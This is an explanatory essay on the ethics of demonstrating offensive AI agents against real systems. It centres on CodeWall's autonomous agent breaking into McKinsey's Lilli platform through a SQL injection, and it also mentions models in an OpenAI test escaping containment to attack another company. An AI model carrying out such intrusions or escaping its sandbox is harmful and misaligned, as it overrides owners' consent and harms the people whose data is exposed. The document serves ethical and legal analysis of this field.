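# The ethics of demonstrating offensive AI on real computer systems

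## What a live demonstration is, and a case that tests every view

In computer security, a live demonstration is an attack on a system in actual use, carried out to show what an attacker or an attacking tool can do. Specialists have argued since the 1990s over whether to publish attack tools and the flaws they rely on, and the argument now extends to AI systems that can carry out attacks. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how quickly AI systems gained this ability. In 2023, language models mostly helped people gather information about a target. By 2025, some research prototypes could match junior professionals, and in 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

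The ethical question is whether researchers or companies may ever demonstrate offensive AI on a system whose owner has not agreed to the attack. This is hard to answer partly because people use "demonstration" for very different things, from a laboratory exercise that affects nobody to a break-in at a working company.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. The US standards institute NIST defines the word more broadly, to include weak security procedures and flaws that somebody might trigger by accident. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. Researchers write a proof-of-concept exploit to prove that a flaw is usable. It works but need not do damage. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has had no chance to fix.

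In a penetration test, a specialist tries to break into a system to find out whether it is possible, normally at the owner's request. Happe and colleagues distinguish this from vulnerability assessment, a mostly automatic search for weaknesses that does not exploit them. In a bug bounty, the owner pays anyone who finds a vulnerability and reports it by the agreed route. Attackers and defenders can also practise on a cyber range, an artificial network that stands in for a real one.

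An offensive agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of a computer attack by itself. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of 54 papers that introduce such systems, defines an agent more technically as one or more language models run in a loop to observe the target, then select and execute the next offensive action. That action might be reconnaissance (mapping the target), exploitation, privilege escalation (turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's), lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next) or exfiltration (copying data out). A chatbot that only advises a human hacker does not qualify. Happe and Cito include systems in which a person approves each command, although the harder ethical questions come from agents that nobody supervises step by step.

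Unlike a conventional scanner, which gives much the same output each time, these agents act differently from run to run, and even their developers may be unable to explain their actions afterwards. An agent will also try to attack any system its user names, whereas an exploit works against only one flaw. That makes the agent dual use, meaning that it can be used for both protection and harm.

### Five kinds of target

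The risks of a demonstration depend heavily on where it takes place. The possible targets can be ordered by how strongly their owners have agreed to it, from most to least.

The artificial range is at the bottom. It has no real customers or data, so in principle an attack there can only break the experimenter's own equipment. The 32-step simulation belongs here, as does most academic work. By Happe and Cito's coding, 44 of the 54 papers involved no outside people or systems that would have called for an ethics review, and 91% described some measure to contain the agent. Containment can fail, however. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in which two models got out and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

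A researcher can also attack a copy of real software on their own machine. This puts no one else's data at risk while the attack runs, but the vulnerability is also present wherever other people run the same program, so those people have an interest in what the researcher does with the knowledge. Software makers test their own products in much the same way. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla, whose use of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in a single release of Firefox.

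Next is a live system whose owner has consented. Commercial penetration tests are ordinarily done on such systems, and the two sides agree rules of engagement beforehand. Amazon has sold an AI agent for these tests since March 2026. A bug bounty is similar, except that the owner consents to testing by anyone who follows the published terms. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* of HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties, each security team publishes what testing it will accept and the conditions for taking part.

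A test can do harm even when the system's owner has consented to it. It may knock out a service or damage records. Customers and employees whose data is on the system can also be affected, though they have usually not agreed to the test, and other people may depend on the system without ever logging in to it. Happe and colleagues give the example of power plants, where even a routine network scan could be catastrophic because the industrial equipment is so easily disrupted.

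The fourth rung is a live system covered only by a general disclosure policy, which is an organisation's public statement of which testing it accepts and how to report findings. Such a policy often includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The US health department (HHS)'s *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for instance, treats good-faith research as authorised but allows researchers to use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists. An owner with such a policy has agreed to testing in general terms, without knowing who will do it, when, or with what tool. The owner therefore cannot take a backup first, and the security staff may be unable to tell the test from a real intrusion while it is happening.

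The top level is a live system attacked without any permission, which is where criminals work. According to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, a group called CyberCartel used a web of AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was after its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other firms. A well-meaning researcher at this level may take far more care than a thief but has no more permission, and the owner, the people in the database and anyone who relies on the service all carry a risk that none of them accepted.

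A non-consenting target is a system whose owner has not agreed to this particular attack, whether or not the owner ever learns of it. This definition covers everything on the top rung. Whether it also covers the fourth rung depends on how one reads the policy.

The ladder measures permission, which is only a rough guide to danger. A clumsy test of a hospital network under a signed contract could hurt more people than an unauthorized probe of a small shop's website.

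### Running, announcing and releasing

Carrying out an AI attack, announcing that it worked, and releasing the tool or exploit that did it have quite different consequences, but news reports tend to describe them as one act.

Carrying out the attack affects the target and the people connected with it. Announcing it affects many more people. The announcement may embarrass the owner or warn other organisations that have made the same mistake, but criminals also learn from it that the attack is feasible and roughly where to look. For the demonstrator, it is a capability claim, a public statement that an AI system can carry out a given kind of attack, and often an advertisement too. Releasing a working exploit or agent has the widest effect, since anyone who obtains it can use it against targets they choose.

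The security profession has two established ways to disclose an individual vulnerability. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the affected maker or owner and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline; Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, allows 90 days. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details immediately to force defenders to act. An offensive agent fits neither well. Someone who writes an exploit for one known flaw can work out whom to warn, but an agent has no particular flaw to report, and Happe and colleagues conclude that coordinated disclosure is "practically infeasible" for it.

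Attacking real systems and releasing attack code also happen separately in practice. Most of the academics in Happe and Cito's audit attacked nothing outside a laboratory, yet 39% of the papers came with public source code, and a further 11% printed the attack prompts without the full code. Only 7% said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons, and 43% did not mention its availability. The danger these papers posed to strangers therefore came mainly from what they released. In early 2026, by contrast, the startup CodeWall broke into a real company and published no code.

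### CodeWall and McKinsey

On 28 February 2026, an agent built by CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall is a London company that builds offensive agents, and its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee at the time. McKinsey's workforce of more than 43,000 had used Lilli since 2023 to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research.

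According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name, no login details and no inside knowledge, and it worked without a human in the loop. It found public documentation for Lilli's programming interface, which described more than 200 endpoints (the addresses through which other software sends requests to the platform). Of these, 22 required no login, and one of the 22 wrote users' search queries into the database.

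There the agent found a SQL injection, an old kind of flaw in which an outsider's text ends up inside a command to the database. Lilli's programmers had guarded against this for the contents of each field in a request, but the software copied the field names straight into the command. The database's error messages repeated those names, and each message revealed a little more of the command's structure. After fifteen attempts, the agent began to receive real data. It then combined this flaw with another to read individual employees' search histories.

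In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo describes the episode as a familiar software failure that happened to reach an AI system. But Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and its outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner also failed to find it.

CodeWall says that the agent had full read and write access within two hours. Price put the cost at $20 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for computing. By CodeWall's count the agent could reach:

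- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files, or at least their names
- 57,000 user accounts
- 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli drew on for its answers

Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how the AI behaves, were stored in the same database. CodeWall says that anyone with write access could have rewritten them with a single command, without changing the software. An intruder might have skewed the advice that consultants received or removed the AI's safeguards. CodeWall does not claim to have altered anything. It calls the testing "verification-only" and says it kept access to the minimum necessary.

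It is uncertain how much data the agent read. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026), a security commentator who had no part in the events, distinguishes between data the agent could reach, data it accessed and data it verifiably took, and finds that CodeWall blurs the three. CodeWall's wording does vary. Above its figures, it refers to data "accessible without authentication", but in the teaser on its *Research & News* page, it refers to what the agent "extracted".

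The distinction matters for the files. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk", so only their names were exposed. CodeWall's post mentions a direct download address for them. CodeWall also told the newspaper that the agent had of its own accord stopped trying to access files, and that it had reported the flaws.

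Outsiders cannot settle such points because CodeWall did not publish screenshots or the exact requests its agent sent. D'Angelo and Kiledjian both find the general course of the attack believable, and McKinsey confirmed that the vulnerability existed. However, CodeWall is the only source for the record counts and the two-hour figure. Kiledjian is sceptical of the two-hour figure because an attacker who has to infer a database's contents piece by piece usually needs longer.

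After the break-in, by CodeWall's timeline and McKinsey's own statement, events ran as follows:

- 28 February: the agent finds the SQL injection, and CodeWall confirms the full chain of attack and documents 27 findings.
- 1 March: CodeWall emails McKinsey's security team with a summary.
- 2 March: McKinsey's head of security acknowledges the email and asks for detailed evidence. The same day McKinsey closes the open endpoints, blocks public access to the documentation and takes its development environment offline.
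- 9 March: CodeWall publishes its account.
- 11 March: McKinsey issues a public statement.

The person close to McKinsey says the first warning came at the end of February, a day or so off CodeWall's date. Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before it appeared and agreed to the publication date.

McKinsey (2026) said that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours. It also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not mention employees' chat messages or accounts, so its statement and CodeWall's claim about what was accessible could both be true.

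Two public registers of AI incidents list the case, though they add little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes it as an actual event of unauthorised access, qualified by "reportedly", and lists only one report, CodeWall's own post. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's entry, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, no client data was compromised. That is a stronger claim than McKinsey's finding of no evidence.

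CodeWall has given two accounts of how far the AI chose the target. The company wrote in its post that the agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to identify high-profile organisations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. The accounts are compatible, since a model that answers such a prompt does suggest targets. But the company also wrote in the post that "we decided to point" the agent at Lilli. Read with Price's account, this indicates that the AI proposed McKinsey using criteria set by a person, and that a human made the decision.

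Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines, while Kiledjian points out nobody has confirmed that Lilli was in scope. The attack belongs on either the fourth rung of the ladder or the top one, depending on who is right.

CodeWall's post ended with an invitation to potential customers, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack doubled as a calling card. CodeWall then announced a break-in at an AI recruiting company on 10 March, another at Boston Consulting Group on 31 March and a third at Bain & Company on 13 April. The company officially launched with new funding in October, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*. For paying customers, its agents work within scopes the customer has authorised.

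### Four positions

People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about whether CodeWall should have attacked Lilli, and whether anyone should carry out such attacks. The strictest position is that nobody may attack a system without its owner's permission, however useful the result. Others think an uninvited demonstration can be justified when the public has enough to gain and the demonstrator keeps the harm small. A third group thinks the conflict is avoidable, because tests on faithful copies, or on systems whose owners consent, can supply the same evidence as an uninvited attack. A fourth group draws on the debate in virology over gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities in order to study them) and wants independent reviewers to approve a risky demonstration before anyone runs it.

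## The view that the owner's permission is always required

Few people defend the permission rule, the strictest of the four positions, without exceptions. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford set out an early and fairly uncompromising version in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1992), but even he allowed a break-in when someone's life depended on it. That exception seldom applies to demonstrations, because they can nearly always wait until the owner replies to a request for permission.

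### The case for a firm rule

The simplest argument is that an intruder wrongs the owner even if nothing breaks. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything clean. You have lost nothing and may never find out. Most people still think the stranger has wronged you, and Ripstein argues that this is because decisions about the house are yours to make. Formosa, Wilson and Richards similarly argue in *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (2021) that we need control over who can access our data and systems to direct our own lives, and that other people often need our consent to access them rightfully.

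This comparison is weaker for a large company than for a person, because a company has no private life to intrude on. But its employees do, and CodeWall's agent read the search histories of individual people at the consulting firm McKinsey, which contained things they had typed for their own use.

It is also doubtful that a break-in can be harmless to the owner, who has no way of knowing what the intruder did. Spafford argued that after a human hacker breaks in, administrators have to check everything even if the hacker did no damage. CodeWall described its attack on McKinsey as verification-only, but McKinsey still brought in an outside forensics firm.

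Another argument for requiring permission is that an attacker cannot see from outside what depends on a system, and asking the owner is the main way to find out. The owner may know that the database also feeds a payroll run, or that one old server crashes when anyone scans it. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of the difficulty of ethical research on networks to the technology's scale, speed, tight coupling, wide distribution and opacity. An offensive agent worsens the problem of speed because it can take many steps before anyone has looked at the first.

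Finally, if researchers may attack without permission whenever the public benefit is large enough, the person who estimates the benefit will usually be the person who wants to attack. A startup that sells offensive agents gets valuable advertising from attacking a famous victim, so even an honest founder will tend to overrate the public's need to know. Criminals could also use the exception as a cover story. Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026) reports that the British government worries a broad legal defence for researchers could be abused in this way.

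These arguments support the rule to different degrees. The trespass argument applies to every uninvited attack, but it only shows that such an attack is a wrong, and a small wrong can sometimes be outweighed. The argument from ignorance would be weaker if developers could reliably confine their agents. The case for a firm rule rests mainly on the worry about self-serving judgement. Even if a few uninvited attacks would be justified, letting attackers decide which ones may lead to worse results overall than forbidding them all. That is an empirical claim, and nobody has good data on it.

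### The Menlo principles applied to an uninvited attack

*The Menlo Report* is the standard statement of research ethics in computer security. Its authors, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, met over sixteen months. They kept the three principles of the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding document of American ethics for medical and behavioural research, and added one about law. The report is guidance and has no legal force. It is addressed to corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, so its intended audience includes companies like CodeWall.

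Respect for persons means that people take part in research voluntarily, after learning what it involves and what the risks are. Dittrich and colleagues extend this principle to people who are not subjects of the research but are affected by it. An uninvited attack does not meet this requirement because nobody has informed the owner or the users.

Consent is not absolute under this principle, though. An ethics board can waive it if four conditions hold:

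- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The research could not practicably go ahead otherwise.
- The subjects receive information afterwards, where appropriate.

The attack on Lilli arguably met the last condition, at least for McKinsey, which heard from CodeWall the next day. It seems not to have met the others, because write access to a working company database is more than a minimal risk and McKinsey was easy to contact. The waiver suits cases like one that Dittrich and colleagues describe, in which researchers study a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cannot find the machines' hundreds of thousands of owners. A board must also grant the waiver, and researchers in this field seldom mention boards. Of the ten papers in Happe and Cito's audit that seemed to call for an ethics review, only one mentioned any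 kind of ethical screening.

**Beneficence** means weighing probable harms against probable benefits, for everyone affected, and planning for what might go wrong. This is the principle most favourable to an uninvited attack, since a researcher who stops early, reports promptly and destroys any data could satisfy it reasonably well. Dittrich and colleagues also say that a board should judge risks against what users already put up with, such as crashes and malicious software. The example in *The Menlo Report* is a researcher whose captured malware might escape by accident despite several layers of protection. It does not obviously extend to a deliberate break-in, though someone could argue that one more careful intruder hardly matters when criminals constantly probe every public system. Dittrich and colleagues also require that the benefits be to society, so CodeWall's publicity does not count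 as a benefit.

**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens. Researchers should not choose a target merely because it is convenient, and the people who carry the risk should have some prospect of benefit. CodeWall had its model look for prominent organisations with public disclosure guidelines. This could be called a fair way to find willing participants, a practice Dittrich and colleagues approve of. But it also makes firms that are open to reports more likely to be attacked than their more secretive competitors.

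**Respect for law and public interest** requires researchers to find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences. A waiver of consent from an ethics board does not remove legal liability under trespass or privacy statutes. This principle also allows an exception. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers may depart from them if they have an ethically defensible justification and are ready to accept responsibility. CodeWall publicly identified itself as the attacker but withheld most of the technical evidence.

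Together, the Menlo principles amount to a strong presumption in favour of permission, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the researcher should normally approve. An advocate of the strict rule can cite the principles against nearly every uninvited demonstration.

### Good intentions and accountability

Formosa and colleagues use five principles from medical ethics and AI ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that outsiders can understand what happened (transparency) and know who is responsible for it (accountability). In discussing penetration testing, Formosa and colleagues separate good results from the other things an attacker owes the owner.

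Formosa and colleagues give the example of Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel who ran a password-cracking program on the company's accounts without authorisation. He broke 48 of the 600 passwords he tried, including a vice president's. Formosa and colleagues have little doubt that Schwartz meant to help, but a coworker reported the cracking before he could present the results to senior management. Intel referred the matter to the police, and Schwartz was convicted of three felonies. A court did not set aside the convictions until 2007. In another example, a 13-year-old Australian who broke into Apple's systems in the hope of a job faced criminal charges, although other uninvited hackers have received money for much the same thing.

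Formosa and colleagues conclude that helping people and avoiding harm are not enough, because the tester must also respect autonomy, rights and transparency. However, they rank none of these five principles above the others and say their relative weight depends on the circumstances. The principles therefore do not set a firm rule, and someone who accepts all five could still think that a large public benefit outweighs a minor trespass.

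Offensive agents make accountability harder to establish. Happe and colleagues point out that responsibility for an agent's actions is spread across the user, the company that trained the model, whoever built the software around it, and others. They add that requiring a human to approve each step gives strangers little protection from a malicious user, who can approve the attack. It works as a safety measure for well-meaning users. The owner's permission at least identifies someone who has accepted the risk and to whom the tester must answer.

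### What the law protects

The main computer-crime statutes in the US and the UK are based on permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Owners can also sue over certain losses. Under the British Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of gaining access that the person knows is unauthorised. The attempt need not succeed or cause damage, and there is no defence for research.

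Both statutes protect the owner's decision about who may access the machine. They do less to protect the people whose data is on it, who have no say in that decision.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice softened the American position by directing federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify under *9-48.000*, the section of the department's manual on this Act, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must design their work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn primarily to make that class of machines or services, or the people who use them, safer. Anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

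This definition does not require the owner's permission, so somebody can break the statute and still avoid a federal charge. Defenders of the strict view can reply that this does not contradict them, because declining to punish an act is different from approving of it. A court can be lenient with a starving person who steals bread and still regard the act as theft. The department seems to take a similar position, since it says the purpose of enforcement is to uphold the legal right of owners and users to keep their systems confidential, intact and available.

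Two details of the policy matter for an AI company. One is the word "solely". If a company breaks into a well-known firm partly to win customers, a prosecutor could argue that testing was not its only purpose. The other is that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. This requirement works better for human hackers than for AI agents. If an agent strays from an approved test onto a stranger's server, its operator may not have known, and the stranger may then have no criminal case even though the intrusion was real.

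The policy also leaves researchers at legal risk. It creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that companies can still bring civil suits and that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader than the federal one. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that it is unclear how much the policy changed in practice. Other federal statutes may also apply. For instance, stealing data to obtain trade secrets may violate the Economic Espionage Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*.

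The British government has promised to reform the Computer Misuse Act but has been slow to do so. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged on 3 December 2025 to create a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they comply with certain safeguards. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) transcribes a committee debate on 24 February in which the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed requiring ministers to review the need for such a defence within a year. In the King's Speech in May, the government announced its plan to amend the Act.

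The plan was very narrow, according to the people who briefed Recorded Future News. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. They would have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which only around 300 people hold, or about 0.4% of the sector's skilled workforce. They would also have to do the testing personally, and nobody has said whether using an AI agent would meet that condition.

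If these reports are right, the defence would not come close to covering what CodeWall, a London company, did to Lilli. The agent kept going well after it found the flaw, and CodeWall says no human was in the loop.

An advocate of strict permission might welcome that. But the proposal is also hard on people whose only intrusion is to confirm a flaw before reporting it, and owners often demand such proof before acting. Industry groups complain that British firms already send sensitive work abroad. Malik, a supporter of reform, argues in Computer Weekly that attackers already use AI to exploit zero-days faster than human teams can sort through them, so a law that deters defenders from using the same tools widens the gap. Peers were still calling for change during a debate on a separate cyber security bill in summer 2026, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers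 call for CMA reform*.

### Three experiments without permission

Researchers have run uninvited experiments on other people's systems and communities before. Three well-known cases give some idea of what happens afterwards, though only one involved breaking into computers.

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Under false names, they emailed its volunteer maintainers a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced new flaws. By their account, they warned the maintainers before anyone could merge the bad code. They had not asked an ethics board beforehand because they did not consider the work research on humans, and the university's board agreed when it later reviewed the study.

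The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, after another set of dubious patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers said the new patches had nothing to do with the experiment, but by then the maintainers no longer trusted them. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Volunteers then had to re-review more than 400 earlier contributions from the university, most of which were fine. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment.

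Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders for permission. Their excuse, that a warning would have spoiled the test, sounds reasonable, but companies that commission penetration tests routinely solve this problem by having a few senior people agree to the test without telling the rest of the staff.

From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion by posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Some comments were written in the voice of invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the reader's age, gender and politics from their past posts.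 Their draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones.

An ethics committee at the university had seen the plan in advance and called the study exceptionally challenging. Its nonbinding advice was to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the value of the results, according to the moderators' public post in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without needing to deceive anyone there.

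The Internet Census of 2012 is the closest of the three to an offensive agent. An anonymous researcher found that a huge number of routers and other devices had no password or a factory-set one such as "admin". The researcher put a small program on about 420,000 of them, used this botnet to survey nearly every address on the internet, and published nine terabytes of data in March 2013. According to the researcher, the program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted and included a contact address for anyone who noticed it.

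This case had no institution to respond to it. The researcher never came forward, and no known prosecution followed. *An Internet Census Taken by an Illegal Botnet* (2014), by Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann, judged the data authentic but found problems with its quality, and noted that legitimate surveys of similar or larger size already existed. In August 2013, computer scientists at the University of Michigan released ZMap, which could scan the internet's whole address space from one ordinary machine in under 45 minutes, so the hijacking had saved perhaps a few months. However, the census did prove how many devices were open to intruders, which a scan that didn't log in could not have proved as directly.

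On balance, these cases support the permission rule. In each, a less intrusive method could have produced most of the knowledge, and in the two university cases, people the researchers had not asked did much of the clearing up. But the cases are famous partly because they caused outrage. Uninvited tests that quietly lead to a fix and the owner's thanks do not become famous, so these three cases are poor evidence about uninvited research in general.

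### Owners with something to hide

One objection to the rule is that it gives a veto to the people with the most to lose from a test. A company that has neglected its security can refuse, and its customers will learn about the problem when criminals find it. The flaw in Lilli had existed for more than two years before CodeWall found it.

Defenders of the rule reply that a refusal is not always a sign of guilt, since a hospital may be unable to risk an outage that week. They add that a researcher can often report signs of trouble, such as a public page listing endpoints that need no login, without entering the system. And if an owner's negligence endangers the public, a regulator, an auditor or a large customer, who has powers and duties that a stranger lacks, can insist on a test.

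These answers are only partly convincing. Owners tend to ignore reports that come without proof, and regulators are slow and cannot check everyone, so some people's data will be stolen because of the permission rule. But the objection justifies, at most, a limited check on one owner, when there is already some reason to suspect a serious flaw and the owner will not listen. It does not justify attacking a company to show what an AI agent can do, because one target is about as good as another for that purpose, and the demonstrator can choose one that agrees.

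### The people in the database

Another objection is that the owner is the wrong person to ask. McKinsey could have given CodeWall permission to attack Lilli without consulting the 43,000 employees who had typed into it or the clients who appeared in the documents. If consent matters because it respects people, the owner's permission seems like a formality.

The usual reply is that owners act on behalf of their users. Dittrich and colleagues accept that a network's owner may sometimes consent for customers whom a researcher cannot practicably ask. This is especially plausible for security tests, which are part of the owner's duty to keep the data safe. The owner can also give users protections that an uninvited attacker does not, such as having the tester work on masked records or sign a confidentiality agreement.

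Still, a proxy's authority has limits. Under *The Menlo Report*, consent to one use of a person's data does not carry over to another, and one member of a group cannot consent for the rest. An employee who accepts that the company's security staff may test the chat system has not obviously agreed that an outside firm's AI agent may read the chats, let alone that the firm may describe them in a blog post. The sensible conclusion is that the owner's permission is necessary but may not be enough. Defenders of the strict view can accept this stricter version, but many ordinary penetration tests would then need more care than they now get.

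A harder form of the objection is that the users' interests can conflict with the owner's, and an uninvited researcher may sometimes serve the users better. If your employer left your private messages open to the internet and refused to hear about it, you might want a careful outsider to prove that they were exposed. Defenders of the strict view reply that the outsider has not asked you either, and is guessing at what you would say. But for users who would rather have the flaw exposed, that guess would be right, and requiring the owner's permission would protect the owner at their expense.

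## The view that public interest can justify an uninvited demonstration

People who defend uninvited demonstrations put first the users who would want a stranger to expose a flaw that the owner refuses to fix. Most defenders accept that a break-in wrongs the owner, but they think a careful intruder can keep that wrong small while the benefit to everyone else is large.

### Why anyone would act uninvited

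Supporters of this view argue that a company saves money by skimping on security, while much of the damage from a data theft falls on customers and employees, who cannot inspect the database that holds their messages. The company therefore has little reason to admit a problem or fix it promptly until somebody makes it public. Guinchard (2022), a legal scholar, says independent researchers play a vital role in finding and reporting flaws, and points out that they risk prosecution when the system's maker has not invited them.

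In a survey by HackerOne, half of the hackers said they had chosen not to disclose a flaw they had found. Of those, 27% said there was no channel for reporting it, and another 27% said the company had been unresponsive in the past. HackerOne sells reporting channels, so it has an interest in these figures.

Probably the best example of uninvited work done well is the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of volunteers who scan the internet for systems with a particular known flaw and warn the owners. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure en notificatie in het licht van NIS2* (Horst, Jansen and Scherpenisse, 2025) describes how the volunteers send each system a "fingerprint", a small test that indicates whether the flaw is present and that should be as unintrusive as possible. During a crisis over flaws in Citrix software, the law did not let the government's cyber security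 centre warn every affected organisation, so DIVD did. Van der Horst, who does research at DIVD, estimates that 41% of its warnings in certain 2023 investigations never reached the right person, partly because public contact records are out of date. Private notice can therefore fail even when nobody is hostile, but breaking into the systems would not have given DIVD better contact details.

Criminals already use AI against real systems without permission. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies while AI agents did the routine work. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that AI makes mistrust between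 companies and researchers more harmful. A researcher who stops to consult a lawyer after finding a flaw delays defenders but not attackers.

If criminals are already using AI agents to break into companies, any particular open flaw is more urgent, because someone else will probably find it soon. But the public then hardly needs a researcher to show that such break-ins are possible. Anthropic had described an espionage campaign of this kind in November 2025, three months before CodeWall attacked Lilli. The public-interest case is therefore strongest for a specific system that people depend on and whose owner will not act, and much weaker for attacks meant to show what AI can do in general.

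### What a disclosure policy permits

CodeWall's first defence is that it had permission, because McKinsey publishes a disclosure policy. That defence depends on the policy's terms, and such policies vary widely. A company can use one to tell outsiders where to send reports, authorise them to test, promise not to sue them, or do some combination of these.

Oliver Wyman, another consulting firm, accepts reports and promises not to pursue people who make them in good faith and without causing harm, but it does not authorise active testing without prior written approval. NCC Group, which tests other firms' security, says its policy is "not an invitation to actively scan" its systems. It also asks people not to use automated scanners, and would presumably object even more strongly to an autonomous agent.

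Other companies are more generous. The publisher McGraw Hill regards research that follows its policy as lawful and waives the parts of its terms of use that would forbid it. Researchers who are unsure whether their work fits the policy must ask before continuing. The software company Precisely promises not to take action over accidental damage if the researcher stayed within its policy's scope and list of permitted actions.

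Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a client whose documents were on the server could still complain. BCG, which CodeWall broke into a few weeks after it broke into McKinsey, excludes the systems and data of third parties from its safe harbour. On a natural reading, that exclusion could cover client files held on BCG's own machines, and those files are much of what makes a consulting firm's database sensitive.

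Explicit invitations to test seem to be rare among the largest firms. In an unsigned tally by diostatus (2026), only one of the Fortune 100, America's biggest companies by revenue, had issued one by June 2026. The tally is rough, and its compilers graded only 22 of the companies directly from the text of their policies.

Price told The Stack that he had authorisation, but he claimed it only for testing "within their guidelines", so whether it covered the demonstration depends largely on what those guidelines allowed. CodeWall's post cites the policy without quoting any part that covers Lilli, and Kiledjian objects that "a disclosure policy is not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database". Enumerating a production database means systematically listing the contents of the live database that the business runs on. Even a policy that covered Lilli could require a tester to stop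 well before doing so.

Price also says that CodeWall requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw. An invited tester would not normally need to ask, although the request may have been a courtesy. McKinsey's friendly response does not settle the matter either, because a company has good reason to be friendly to a stranger who has been inside its database and intends to write about it.

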